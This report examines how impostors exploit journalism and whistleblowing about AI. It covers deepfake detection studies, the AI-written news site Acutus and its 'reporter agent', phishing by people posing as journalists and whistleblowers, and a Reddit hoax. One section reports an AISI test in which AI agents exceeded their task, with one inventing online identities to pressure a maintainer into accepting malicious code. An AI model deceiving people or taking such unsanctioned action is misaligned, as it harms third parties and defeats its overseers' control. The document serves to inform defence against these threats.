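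Most of those clips came from an older collection. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent video generators to make five-second silent clips of people speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. Viewers identified 52.6% of these as AI-generated, barely better than guessing, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% for fakes from two earlier collections. The viewers were judging whether a video was real, not whether it showed someone they knew. Sound may help, since 195 viewers in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) caught 72% of the deepfakes. But they were as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos, even though they misjudged the deepfakes more often.

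The table shows the share of clips that people accepted as genuine. People who couldn't tell fake clips from real ones at all would accept both equally often.

| Study | Question | Fakes accepted | Real clips accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Same speaker in both clips? | 83% (median) | 100% (median) |
| Barrington and colleagues | Real voice or AI? | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | Human voice or AI? | 58% | 62% |
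| Müller and Choong | Real speech or fake? | 29% | 64% |
| Arisoy and colleagues, famous faces | Is this the named person? | 32% | 90% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Real video or AI? | 47% | 76% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Real video or deepfake? | 28% | 79% |

All of these people judged recordings. On a live call, the software has to swap the face as the caller moves, and the person at the other end can ask the caller to do something unexpected. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tests such requests against two real-time face-swap tools, but it used only six volunteers, and software rather than people judged the responses. Its results therefore can't show how likely a reporter is to notice a swapped face on a call.

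### Keeping up a conversation

Barrington and colleagues found some evidence that voice clones are easier to detect in longer, unscripted speech. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, the typical score was 57% for clips of people reading a script and 77% for unscripted answers. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions.

The advice is sensible, but the clones in that experiment were repeating what a real person had already said. In a live call, a person or a machine has to come up with the answers. Bhatti and colleagues describe ViKing, a research system that combines a language model with a synthetic voice and makes its own phone calls. In controlled experiments, it got people to disclose sensitive information at substantial rates. Bhatti and colleagues also cite evidence that people often comply with scam callers even when they are suspicious.

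In December 2025, a deepfake researcher writing in Fortune (2025) expected software to generate entire video-call participants in real time. US prosecutors said fraudsters were already using AI to impersonate executives on calls.

### Alleged use against thousands of companies

In a case outside AI oversight, prosecutors announced charges in New York in November 2026 against three people accused of stealing about $129 million by impersonating chief executives and lawyers. The indictment alleges that the group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, including hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company (ABC News, *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys*, 2026). Accounting staff allegedly received an email that seemed to come from their chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction. In a phone or video call that followed,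 the group used AI to imitate the executive's voice and sometimes the executive's image. The supposed executive then referred the staff to a lawyer at a major firm, also impersonated by the group, who told them where to send the money.

No court has tested these allegations. The three were arrested in Europe and were awaiting extradition in early November, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). If the indictment is right, AI impersonation of particular people has worked well enough to steal large sums, but the number of companies approached doesn't show how often it succeeded. The cloned voice was also only part of the alleged deception. A plausible e-mail came first and a supposed lawyer followed, and one of the accused allegedly played lawyers himself from a handwritten script.

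Advice on spotting this kind of fraud doesn't transfer easily to whistleblowing. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* tells readers to be wary of anyone who wants a financial matter handled quickly and quietly, but a genuine whistleblower reporting a dangerous model may well want their report handled the same way.

### When the impersonator is an AI agent

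In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

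AISI had given the agents a hard cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse turned off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and it found no evidence of resulting harm.

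Experts disagree about how to interpret the incident. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that the agents were asked to hack and did so, and she worries more about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, takes the agents' behaviour itself very seriously because several developers' models have now used methods that nobody authorised.

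Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. This matters for oversight channels because it means the impersonator need not be a person. An agent that invents colleagues to support a piece of code could in principle invent witnesses to support a report. That is still only a fear, since the maintainer was not a regulator or a reporter, and the agent's invented identities don't show that it could have passed for someone the maintainer knew.

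### Can software detect the fakes?

Software can detect fake speech better than human listeners, at least when the fakes are of a familiar kind. Müller and Choong's detector was right about 94.5% of clips, while the players of their game were right about 68.7%. The detector's accuracy fell to about 84% on fakes from two of the ten families of speech systems, and Müller and Choong warn that such detectors do poorly on fakes from unfamiliar systems.

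The problem is worse for video. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, all trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. They measured how often each detector rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. Guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 94.3% on a fairly recent set of fakes but 49.8% on clips from the new generators. The best of the nine scored 69.7% on the new clips.

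Training on recent material doesn't necessarily solve this. *HumanForge* (2026) reports that a detector trained on clips from the video generator Kling was right 98.75% of the time on Kling's clips, but only about 50% of the time on clips from most other generators, which is no better than guessing. Training on clips from Google's Veo carried over well to some other generators, including Kling, but hardly at all to several more. A newsroom therefore can't tell from a detector's advertised accuracy how well it will detect clips from a new generator.

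Even a detector that kept its accuracy would flag mostly genuine callers at an office that rarely receives fakes. If one call in a thousand is fake and the detector is right 94.5% of the time, then in a thousand calls it will flag about 55 genuine callers and probably the one impostor. An office that hung up on everyone flagged would turn away far more sources than impostors.

### Why an official might do better or worse

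The people in these experiments had little at stake and usually judged only a few seconds of sound or video. They were also paying full attention, and Barrington and colleagues think people are more likely to be fooled in ordinary life, when they are paying less. Officials may do better because they know whether they were expecting the call and whether the request is normal, and they can ask a colleague or follow a rule that requires a second check. None of these experiments measured how many impostors get past an office with such a rule, and the reports of the New York charges don't explain what checks the defrauded companies had.

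The software maintainer could read the code, which was malicious no matter who had sent it. A regulator who receives a report about a test inside a private company often can't inspect the test, so they have to rely much more on who is reporting it.

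## What happens when someone poses as a journalist?

A source who gets a request for comment from an unfamiliar reporter has to decide whether to answer before knowing much about the sender. In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, was asked to comment for a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. The sender, "Michael Chen", claimed to report for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Nobody has found a reporter of that name at Acutus, or any other human reporter there.

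### An invented reporter

Calvin sent a screenshot to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that investigates AI companies. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) describes what looked wrong. The sender had given the article's full title before Calvin answered any questions, the framing was loaded, and Calvin could reply only in writing. The email came from a generic address, which was odd for a site that advertised many contributors. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, rated the email "fully AI-generated".

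Johnston then examined the site, which had published 94 full-length articles since its launch on 29 December 2025. They covered subjects from AI policy to pharmacy reform, and the site listed no bylines, masthead or named editors. The AI detector Pangram classed 69% of the articles as wholly AI-generated, another 28% as partly AI-generated, and only three articles as human work. Johnston finds the company's claim of a near-zero false-positive rate credible, but detectors often do worse on unfamiliar material than their makers advertise.

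The site's own code is better evidence. The code that Acutus sent to every visitor's browser included parts of the editors' private dashboard. Whoever set up an article could give the AI background material to draw on, and could propose questions for what the dashboard called "the AI interviewer". A large button was labelled "Generate Story Draft". The code also mentioned a "reporter agent", and one page of the dashboard was for interviews "submitted by the agent".

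Anyone could also open the site's database, which recorded how Acutus had produced each piece. An automated reviewer flagged problems in a draft, and someone, presumably a person, marked them as resolved. In the typical article, 44 seconds passed between the first problem resolved and the last, and Acutus published the article ten seconds later. The reviewer had rated 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, but Acutus published all of them.

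This code makes it hard to believe that human reporters wrote the articles. It is less certain who or what emailed Calvin. Johnston concludes that Chen "appears to be the AI agent", which is the most likely explanation, but a person could also have pasted AI-written text into an email. Calvin would have been about equally deceived either way. The difference matters more for how many people Acutus could approach, since an agent can write to hundreds of experts without its owner's attention.

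At least one expert answered in good faith. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "pleased to share my thoughts" with Acutus, which he took to be the work of independent journalists. He linked to an Acutus article on hiring people for their skills, which quoted him and was published eight days before a bill on the same subject headed to the House floor. Johnston doesn't suggest that Acutus misquoted Fuller. But the site gained a Harvard professor's name, while many of its other quotes seemed to come from existing web pages and some came from unnamed Republican strategists whose views matched the article's.

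Chen also wrote to critics of the AI industry. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, reported that Chen asked it in February 2026 to respond to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism" (*Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*).

The approaches that could have done the most damage went to people who had no part in the argument. John Sherman, a broadcast journalist who campaigns on AI safety, had suggested on a podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus ran a critical article that named every client listed by Sherman's video production and consulting firm, which has nothing to do with the podcast. Acutus claimed to have asked each client whether it knew of the remarks and intended to keep working with the firm. None agreed to comment, but according to Acutus one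 "privately indicated" that it no longer worked with Sherman.

A real newspaper might well have covered Sherman's remark, and its reporter might have called a client, but Sherman could then have complained to a named reporter and an editor. Johnston's account of these approaches is based on Acutus's own article, so some of the messages may never have been sent. Any message that was sent gave its recipient a reason to drop Sherman, whether or not anyone read the article.

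### Who ran Acutus, and who paid?

The evidence gets weaker as it moves from the site to its owners, and weaker again from the owners to OpenAI.

Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus. Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written one and shared another. Acutus had quoted Hynes in an article without mentioning any connection, and its articles often favoured industries that appear on Novus's public list of clients, such as drug makers and New Hampshire home builders. This is decent circumstantial evidence that Novus was involved in the site. Neither Johnston's article nor the follow-up four months later includes a reply from Novus or Hynes.

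The client list also includes Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Its chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a $125 million super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums). According to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, the super PAC's stated goal is to oppose state-level AI regulation and support pro-AI candidates. Its main backers are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. About 15% of Acutus's articles covered AI, and Johnston thought they repeated the super PAC's arguments.

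Johnston inferred, with the caveat "If I'm right", that the committee might be using Acutus to push its agenda. A consulting firm on a client list could have hired Novus for something else. Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial, and got no answer from the company before publication. Johnston also has a stake in the dispute because he is a critic of OpenAI and says the same political network had targeted him. His stake is a reason to be careful with his inference, but not with the code, which any visitor could inspect.

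Leading the Future then confirmed part of what Johnston had inferred. In a statement quoted by the AI newsletter Obsolete, the committee said it did not use Acutus and had not known of the platform before the article appeared. "It appears that a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", the committee wrote, adding that it had stopped working with the vendor. Johnston's article contains no evidence that the committee knew.

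OpenAI denies any corporate affiliation with the committee and has said that Brockman and his wife supported it in a personal capacity. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes a May 2026 text message from Nathan Leamer, who runs the committee's sister organisation, Build American AI, saying that OpenAI was one of four entities funding the project. The committee's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Transformer that neither the committee nor any affiliated group had ever received OpenAI money. Both men could be sincere if Leamer was using the company's name loosely to mean Brockman, its president, but that is a guess.

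Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* reports that by August the site was still online but had published nothing since Johnston's article. It repeats the link to Novus without adding evidence, and calls Acutus a dismal failure that hardly anyone read. That is a fair judgment of Acutus as a propaganda site, but it could collect answers from Fuller and worry Sherman's clients without having readers.

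### A real reporter's name

Whoever ran Acutus made up a reporter. Impostors in Taiwan used a well-known one.

In April 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), a news organisation based in Washington, and 42 media partners published *China Targets*, which described how Beijing threatens and coerces its critics abroad. In May, Kuochun Hung, chief operating officer of the Taiwanese media outlet Watchout, received an email from someone claiming to be Yi-Shan Chen of ICIJ. The real Chen edits *CommonWealth*, a respected Taiwanese magazine, and has worked with ICIJ on many investigations, though not as an employee. The impostor asked for an interview about impeachment proceedings, Taiwan's divided government and Watchout's plans for events with civil society groups.

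Hung, who works for an outlet that monitors information manipulation, was suspicious from the start. The questions were too basic for a senior journalist, the sender had written Chen's name in English rather than Chinese, and the address wasn't ICIJ's. Hung played along on LINE, a messaging app popular in Taiwan, but didn't click when the impostor sent a link to a supposed list of interview questions. The link came with a remark that information security is very important for journalists, a reminder most of them would find unnecessary, as ICIJ points out.

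The impostor wrote again a few weeks later with questions about American security strategy and religious organisations in Taiwan. Most of the messages arrived during office hours, which Hung also thought unusual for a reporter. One link the impostor sent ended in a tag showing that it had come from ChatGPT. In December, after Hung complained of a faulty phone, the impostor offered to send a new Samsung. Hung accepted, curious whether someone would tamper with it, but no phone arrived. At least five people in Taiwan heard from someone posing as Chen, including a city councillor and a legislative assistant, and two of them were offered phones.

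Other impostors also used ICIJ's name. One told a Taiwanese foreign ministry official that "headquarters", a word journalists seldom use for their newsroom, had supplied the official's contact details. Another contacted an employee of the Uyghur Human Rights Project over the messaging app Signal. When the employee asked for an email as proof of identity, the impostor sent one with an invitation to take part in an ICIJ project that didn't exist. The email didn't prove that the sender worked for ICIJ, since an impostor can have an email account too. The impostor then returned to Signal with a link to a page built to steal the employee's password.

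In *Tall Tales*, Brown, Scott and colleagues (2026) traced these approaches for the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that studies digital threats to civil society. They call the group responsible GLITTER CARP. Over nine months, it used more than a hundred web domains to try to get into the email accounts of dozens of people, including Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists. It also sent a fake security alert to Scilla Alecci, who had coordinated *China Targets*. A second group wrote to Alecci, posing as a Chinese whistleblower.

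Brown and colleagues conclude "with high confidence" that both groups worked at the request of the Chinese government. They base this on the targets, technical traces, and earlier reports of attacks from the same servers. They couldn't say which agency gave the orders. The security company Proofpoint had also seen GLITTER CARP target Taiwan's semiconductor industry, which has little to do with exiled activists, so Brown and colleagues suspect a private contractor with several government clients. China's embassy in Washington told ICIJ that China opposes all cyber attacks and that transnational repression, the harassment of critics abroad, is "a completely fabricated narrative".

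The attackers seem to have relied on AI without checking its work closely. One email to a Tibetan activist, from a supposed human rights researcher, contained three different names for its sender. Such slips suggest that the group preferred sending many messages to perfecting a few, so losing one target such as Hung would have mattered little. Other impostors may be less clumsy, since people can report only the deceptions they notice. The known cases therefore can't show how many others answered the questions or typed in a password.

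### The view from inside ChatGPT

Investigators usually see only the messages that reach a suspicious recipient. In one case OpenAI could also see some of the drafting, because the operators used ChatGPT for it. OpenAI's *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (2025) describes a small network of accounts that the company banned. Their users wrote prompts in Chinese, mostly during business hours in mainland China, and generated messages from supposed employees of "Focus Lens News", "BrightWave Media Europe" and a consultancy called "Visionary Advisory Group". The case first appeared in OpenAI's full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which labels it "Likely China-origin activity". This is a weaker claim than the Citizen Lab's, because it doesn't attribute the activity to the government.

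The operators of Focus Lens News publicly presented it as an independent European outlet for news and analysis, but in their prompts to ChatGPT they described it as cover for collecting intelligence. They had ChatGPT write posts and biographies for X accounts that posed as journalists and analysts. They also used it to translate messages that seemed meant to draw information out of the recipients. Some of these messages appeared online as replies to real journalists and researchers. Others looked like private messages, which OpenAI couldn't trace.

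The operators also offered money. According to instructions they had ChatGPT translate, the consultancy would pay $2,000 an hour for an interview about US economic and financial policy. The operators also translated offers to buy classified documents. Reporters at most news organisations don't pay sources, so an offer of money from one ought to put people off, but consultancies do pay experts for their time. Someone who would refuse to leak to a newspaper might agree to an hour's paid conversation about their field, and the same operators could pose as either reporters or consultants.

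OpenAI found little sign that the public side of the campaign worked. The Focus Lens News account had 17,000 followers, but someone had opened it under another name in 2014 and left it silent for almost ten years, so the operators had probably acquired a hijacked account along with its followers. OpenAI placed the campaign at the low end of the second of six levels on a scale of influence, because it was active on several platforms but few real people shared its posts. OpenAI had too little evidence to judge whether anyone answered the private messages, which matters more for an intelligence operation. Like Hung's impostor, the operators carelessly left a clue, a menu item in Chinese on the English version of the consultancy's website.

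### The FBI's Associated Press journalist

Governments that protect the press by law have also posed as journalists, and did so long before language models. In 2007 the FBI was looking for the author of a series of bomb threats against Timberline High School in Washington State. An agent posing as an Associated Press (AP) journalist wrote to the suspect's anonymous account on the social network MySpace and asked for comment on a draft article. When the suspect hesitated, the agent replied that he would rather not know who the suspect was, since writers are not allowed to reveal their sources. He then sent links to the invented article and some photographs. When the suspect clicked, hidden software revealed the computer's location, and police arrested a 15-year-old student.

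The public learned of the ruse only in 2014, when a privacy researcher spotted it in FBI documents. James Comey, then the FBI director, defended it as proper under the rules of the time. The AP objected that the FBI had stolen its name and damaged its credibility. It also pointed out that the suspect could have passed the false story on to thousands of people, who would have believed the AP wrote it.

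The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the case in 2016 and found that the agents had broken no policy, because in 2007 the FBI neither banned the practice nor required special approval for it. Three months before the review came out, the FBI adopted an interim policy requiring approval from headquarters, including the deputy director. The inspector general welcomed the change, but the AP was "deeply disappointed" by the findings, which it thought effectively condoned what the FBI had done.

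The FBI had a much better reason than the other impostors, since it was trying to protect a school, but the AP's objection applies whatever the reason. The agent won the suspect's trust with the promise of confidentiality that real reporters depend on, and a source who has heard of the case has to wonder whether the next person who makes that promise is really a reporter. The 2016 policy restricted the practice and made it rarer but didn't ban it.

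### What this could do to warnings about AI

These cases show that people with political aims pose as journalists, but none shows a fake reporter unmasking an insider at an AI company. Only Acutus concerned AI policy, and its known targets were campaigners and an academic, none of whom had a company's secrets to give away.

The clearest danger is that an impostor learns who is talking. Rebekah Brown, who led the Citizen Lab's investigation, thinks the attacks on ICIJ began because someone in China wanted to know, after *China Targets*, "who's talking to you, what are you working on now?" Many people might want to know the same about the more than two dozen sources behind Axios's story on unreleased models. Someone posing as a reporter following up on that story could identify a source without getting a document or a password, because an employee who replied that they had already said all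 they could would have revealed that they were one.

Answers can also end up in places the speaker never agreed to. Acutus let any publisher reprint its articles for free, and Johnston found files on the site that invited AI companies' software to read the articles. An evaluator's careful remark, trimmed to sound reassuring, could reach other news sites and perhaps chatbots' answers without anyone visiting Acutus. So far this is only a possibility, since Acutus quoted Fuller accurately as far as anyone has reported. The documented misuse of its reporter's role is the pressure put on Sherman's clients.

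Sources may then avoid real reporters. Robert Faturechi, an investigative reporter at ProPublica, discovered that someone was using his name and photograph to question people connected with the war in Ukraine. A Canadian military official and a Latvian businessman who supplies equipment to Ukrainian forces both warned him. Faturechi worries that potential sources who doubt his identity "may be less likely to engage". He offers no figures, which would be hard to collect because there is no record of sources who decide not to write.

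Some of the harm is still visible. When Faturechi asked Cooper Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, for an interview about the impersonation, Quintin insisted on a video call in case the request came from another impostor. A video call is a small nuisance for a technologist who speaks in public, but a whistleblower may not want to show their face or even let a stranger hear their voice.

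Runa Sandvik, a security expert who advises ProPublica, told Faturechi that journalists should be very public about being impersonated, so that people know to check. She is probably right, but every published warning also makes researchers suspect more of the reporters who contact them. The warning therefore needs to come with a check that researchers can carry out.

### Would a look at the masthead have been enough?

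A reader who commented on Johnston's article thought that Acutus was the work of someone unprincipled and ignorant of journalism. The reader also thought that the people it fooled could have avoided all harm simply by looking for its masthead, the list of who runs and writes for a publication.

The objection is a good one in the case of Acutus. The site had no masthead, and a web search turned up no reporter called Michael Chen, so Calvin and Johnston needed no special skill to become suspicious. Fuller did answer, but he was talking about hiring practices and had little reason to investigate. An engineer about to describe a failed safety test would have much more reason to spend five minutes on a search.

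The check has two weaknesses even here. Software that can write 94 articles can also write a list of editors with biographies, so a future site like Acutus may have a masthead. Some honest journalists would also fail the check, because freelancers don't appear on mastheads and new publications often lack one. The same reader complained that Model Republic, the Midas Project publication that carried Johnston's exposé, listed no author on its "about" page.

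Checking a masthead doesn't expose an impostor who uses a real reporter's name, because the name is on it. Anyone who looked up Faturechi would have found a ProPublica reporter with the same face as in the impostor's profile picture. Anyone who searched for Yi-Shan Chen would have found a distinguished editor with real ties to ICIJ. The impostors in Taiwan also copied ICIJ's *China Targets* page onto their own server and changed only the contact address, so that a cautious recipient who followed their link would find what looked like confirmation.

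Suppose, for illustration, that 6 in every 100 approaches to a researcher are fake, 3 from invented outlets and 3 from people using real reporters' names. If a masthead check exposes all the invented outlets and clears all the real reporters, 94 genuine approaches and 3 fake ones pass, so about 3% of those that pass are fake. On the simple model given earlier, that is low enough to justify answering for a researcher who has 20 times as much to lose as to gain. But impostors can read the same advice and switch to real reporters' names. If all 6 use real names, they all pass, and the fake share returns to 6%, which is too high for that researcher to answer.

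The Latvian businessman exposed Faturechi's impostor by contacting the real Faturechi. He had offered the impostor a phone call, which the impostor declined, and then insisted on a video call. The impostor sent instructions that seemed designed to capture his email account, so he wrote to the real Faturechi on LinkedIn. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Posing as a journalist on Signal and WhatsApp* recommends a similar check to everyone, which is to ignore the details in the message and look up the reporter's contact details where the newsroom publishes them. Faturechi's page at ProPublica lists his Signal name and email address for this purpose. The check works even when the impostor uses a real reporter's name, because an impostor can copy a name and a photograph but normally can't answer messages sent to the reporter's own account.

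In 2026, an impostor gained control of the Signal username that The Intercept, an American news site known for publishing leaks, listed for sources on its own tip page, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Impersonator took over The Intercept’s Signal tipline username to solicit sources*. Nobody has explained how the impostor got it. Signal releases a username if its owner changes it or lets the account lapse, and anyone can then register it, so the impostor may not have had to break into anything.

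Since February, an X account calling itself The Intercept's "Investigative Intake" had been asking for tips and directing people to that username. Drop Site News' *A Third Party Breached The Intercept’s Signal Tip Line* (2026) reported that by May the account had replied about 100 times to posts by members of Congress and government officials. A federal employee who saw one of those replies and checked the username against The Intercept's website would have found that it matched.

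The Intercept's lawyer told Drop Site that it had "received no information that any source was compromised". This is limited reassurance, because anyone who wrote to the tip line during those months reached the impostor instead of The Intercept. On 30 June The Intercept announced a new username and warned readers not to use the old one, but it gave no advice to people who might already have used it.

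## What happens when someone poses as a whistleblower or a lab employee?

Reporters also have to judge whether strangers are who they claim to be. On 2 January 2026, a new Reddit account called "Trowaway_whistleblow" published a confession, supposedly by a software engineer about to leave a large food-delivery company. The writer didn't name the company but accused it of slowing ordinary deliveries so that priority orders would look faster, and of charging customers a fee that paid for lobbying against drivers' unions. The worst accusation was that the company gave drivers a "desperation score". Its software supposedly flagged drivers who accepted badly paid orders without hesitating, then stopped offering them better-paid ones.

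The confession was a hoax and had nothing to do with the dangers of AI systems. But it left an unusually full record of how a fake insider behaves under questioning, because the hoaxer spent a weekend trying to convince reporters and some of them described how they had checked the story.

The post received more than 87,000 upvotes and about 5,000 comments on Reddit, and more than 36 million views on X, according to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026). It was easy to believe because delivery companies had been through real scandals over drivers' tips and a secret Uber tool for avoiding officials.

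### Eighteen pages overnight

Casey Newton, who founded the technology newsletter Platformer, wrote to the account and shared a Signal contact. The hoaxer replied nine minutes later. In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, Newton describes asking for proof of identity and receiving a photo of a plausible-looking Uber Eats employee badge with the name hidden. Newton asked for more proof, and the hoaxer claimed to be afraid of getting caught but agreed to look for some.

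The next morning the hoaxer sent an 18-page technical paper, marked "Confidential" on every page and supposedly written by a behavioural economics group at Uber. Most of it described the system behind the desperation score, with charts, diagrams and formulas. Newton admits he found it convincing at first, because it resembled real AI papers and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense.

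The paper also supported every claim in the Reddit post, including some that had no place in a description of software, such as those about evading regulators. It ended with proposals to find distressed drivers through their Apple Watches and to listen for crying through their phones. Newton, who was eager for a scoop, still thought it looked like proof of wrongdoing. The hoaxer mentioned that other reporters had the paper too, and asked when Newton would publish. Newton asked whether a current or former colleague could help explain it. "Not really", the hoaxer answered, and Newton grew suspicious.

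Newton then uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which can detect an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to images. Gemini reported that Google AI had edited or generated most or all of the picture. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the hoaxer wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted the Signal account a few hours later.

Newton also showed the paper to a former engineer at a ride-sharing company, who found various mistakes. The engineer explained that such companies run experiments and write them up in narrow reports, rather than setting out plans for exploiting workers in a confidential paper.

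Others reached the same conclusion in different ways. The Verge, a technology news site, ran the Reddit post through eight AI tools. Five classified it as likely AI-generated, two as human-written, and one was inconclusive, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*. Uber told The Verge that badges with the Uber Eats logo don't exist. Harry Campbell, who runs a website for drivers, could assess the post without contacting the hoaxer. In Restaurant Business' *Dubious Reddit post about food delivery strikes nerve*, he points out that customers who pay for priority get their food first when a driver is carrying several orders, so the claim about slowed deliveries was wrong.

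AI probably wrote the post, but that is weak evidence of a hoax. As one Slashdot reader argued, a real employee might ask a chatbot to rewrite a complaint to disguise their style. The badge is much better evidence, since someone with a real badge doesn't need to generate one. But Gemini's answer covered editing as well as generation, so an employee who used Google's AI to hide their name on a real badge could conceivably set off the same warning. Uber's statement removed that doubt, though Uber was the company the hoaxer was accusing.

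### What the denials were worth

DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, responded first, although the post hadn't named DoorDash. An Uber executive wrote that the post was "definitively not about us" and probably invented, and Grubhub also denied that the claims applied to it. The denials seem to have been accurate, but readers couldn't learn much from them because a guilty company would have issued them too. DoorDash's head of corporate affairs, Elizabeth Jarvis-Shean, told Axios that the company would have responded the same way even if it had known about the AI. DoorDash had also published a blog post meant partly for chatbots to read.

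An AI company would probably be just as quick to deny an anonymous employee's accusation. Reporters can learn more by asking about a specific detail, as The Verge did with the badge, than by asking whether the whole story is true.

### Why the paper would once have been credible

Newton thinks that for most of his career he would have found a paper like this highly credible, largely because it would have taken so long to make. Hardly anyone would have written 18 technical pages, or made a fake badge, just to trick a reporter. A forger can now produce the paper in minutes and the badge in seconds. Spence's model predicts this loss of credibility when people with nothing true to report can produce the same evidence with little effort.

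Newton adds that no good reporter would have published the story based on one document and an unknown source, though plenty would have spent time investigating it. That standard gives newspapers some protection against false stories, but millions of people had read the post online before anyone checked it. Jones (2026) reports in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some news outlets also gave the allegations credibility early on.

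Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* judged that the hoax had directly harmed almost nobody. Alex Schultz, a Hard Reset reporter who also received the fake paper, concluded that the hoaxer meant to defame Uber Eats. The Pixel Envy blogger who quotes Schultz in *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* worries more broadly that believing a fake too readily undermines the plentiful evidence that delivery workers are exploited. A forger could use the same trick against AI companies by inventing an incident much like the real ones they have disclosed, in which models broke out of tests.

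### "Bai Bin" and the reporter's inbox

The food-delivery hoaxer apparently wanted a story in the news. In another case from outside AI, a supposed whistleblower wrote to Scilla Alecci of ICIJ in June 2025 for a different reason.

The sender used the name Bai Bin. That month, Chinese media had reported that a court assistant of that name had stolen money and fled to Japan. In the email, "Bai" claimed that the charges were a cover-up and that he had secret documents about a $10 million embezzlement scheme involving China's top anti-corruption agency. An article in *China Targets*, the investigation Alecci had coordinated, had mentioned the same agency. "Bai" praised ICIJ's work and sent a link to the documents.

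The link led to a genuine Google sign-in page, where Alecci would have given an outside app permission to use her email. The people behind "Bai" could then have read, sent and deleted her messages without her password. A second login step, such as a code sent to her phone, wouldn't have stopped them. Brown and colleagues warn that such access can survive a password change. ICIJ concluded that the sender was after information about its sources.

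Alecci didn't click. The tone was oddly formal, some sentences ended in a dash, and the name on the email account wasn't Bai's. She kept writing to find out who was behind the emails, and asked several times to receive the documents another way. That request was a good test, because someone who wants a reporter to read documents can usually find a second way to send them. "Bai" assured her that the link was secure, and several weeks later sent another link of the same kind. After more than a dozen emails, he complained of being "quite frustrated" at the time he had spent.

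The deception was otherwise careful. Three days before the first email, an X account in Bai's name had posted the same story at length. It also had photographs of him and replied to commenters. Brown and colleagues think the attackers probably ran this account so that a reporter who looked Bai up would find it. They also think the real Bai probably exists, although ICIJ couldn't locate him. If he has something to reveal, he will now struggle to get reporters to open his emails.

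The same group, which Brown and colleagues call SEQUIN CARP, seems to have chosen its stories to suit each reporter. A journalist who covers the Pentagon heard from someone offering information about protests planned for a US Army parade. In September 2025 a second false whistleblower offered Alecci evidence of misconduct by a multinational company and government officials, but she didn't reply.

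A newsroom that publishes only what it has confirmed has a decent defence against the food-delivery hoaxer. The same rule wouldn't have protected Alecci, because the attackers only needed her to open the documents, which is how a careful reporter starts checking. A false story harms the company it accuses and the people who believe it, whereas access to Alecci's email would have exposed people who had written to her in confidence, perhaps long before "Bai" appeared.

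A reporter who covers AI companies could receive the same kind of email, offering transcripts from a model that escaped its test. The more real insiders the reporter knows, the more valuable such an attack is.

### Real accounts, false messages

Impostors have also used the real accounts of AI company staff. In June 2023 someone briefly took over the X account of Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and a year later someone hijacked the account of its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In September 2024 a post on the researcher Jason Wei's account announced a cryptocurrency called "$OPENAI". The next day, posts on OpenAI's press account, OpenAI Newsroom, promoted a similar token, and some users could still see them an hour later (Bloomberg's *OpenAI News Account on X Compromised, Sends Crypto Posts* (2024)). That morning, a member of OpenAI's security staff had warned employees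 about a rise in account takeovers.

The hijackers seem to have wanted money, and their posts looked suspicious because few people expect an AI researcher to advertise a new coin. A false warning about a dangerous model would have looked far more natural coming from Wei or Pachocki. Whoever hijacked the press account could also have used it to deny a true warning in the company's name. Bloomberg did not report that either happened.

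Criminals more often borrow a company's name without breaking into anything. Microsoft described several such campaigns in 2026, and stressed that none of the AI companies had suffered a breach:

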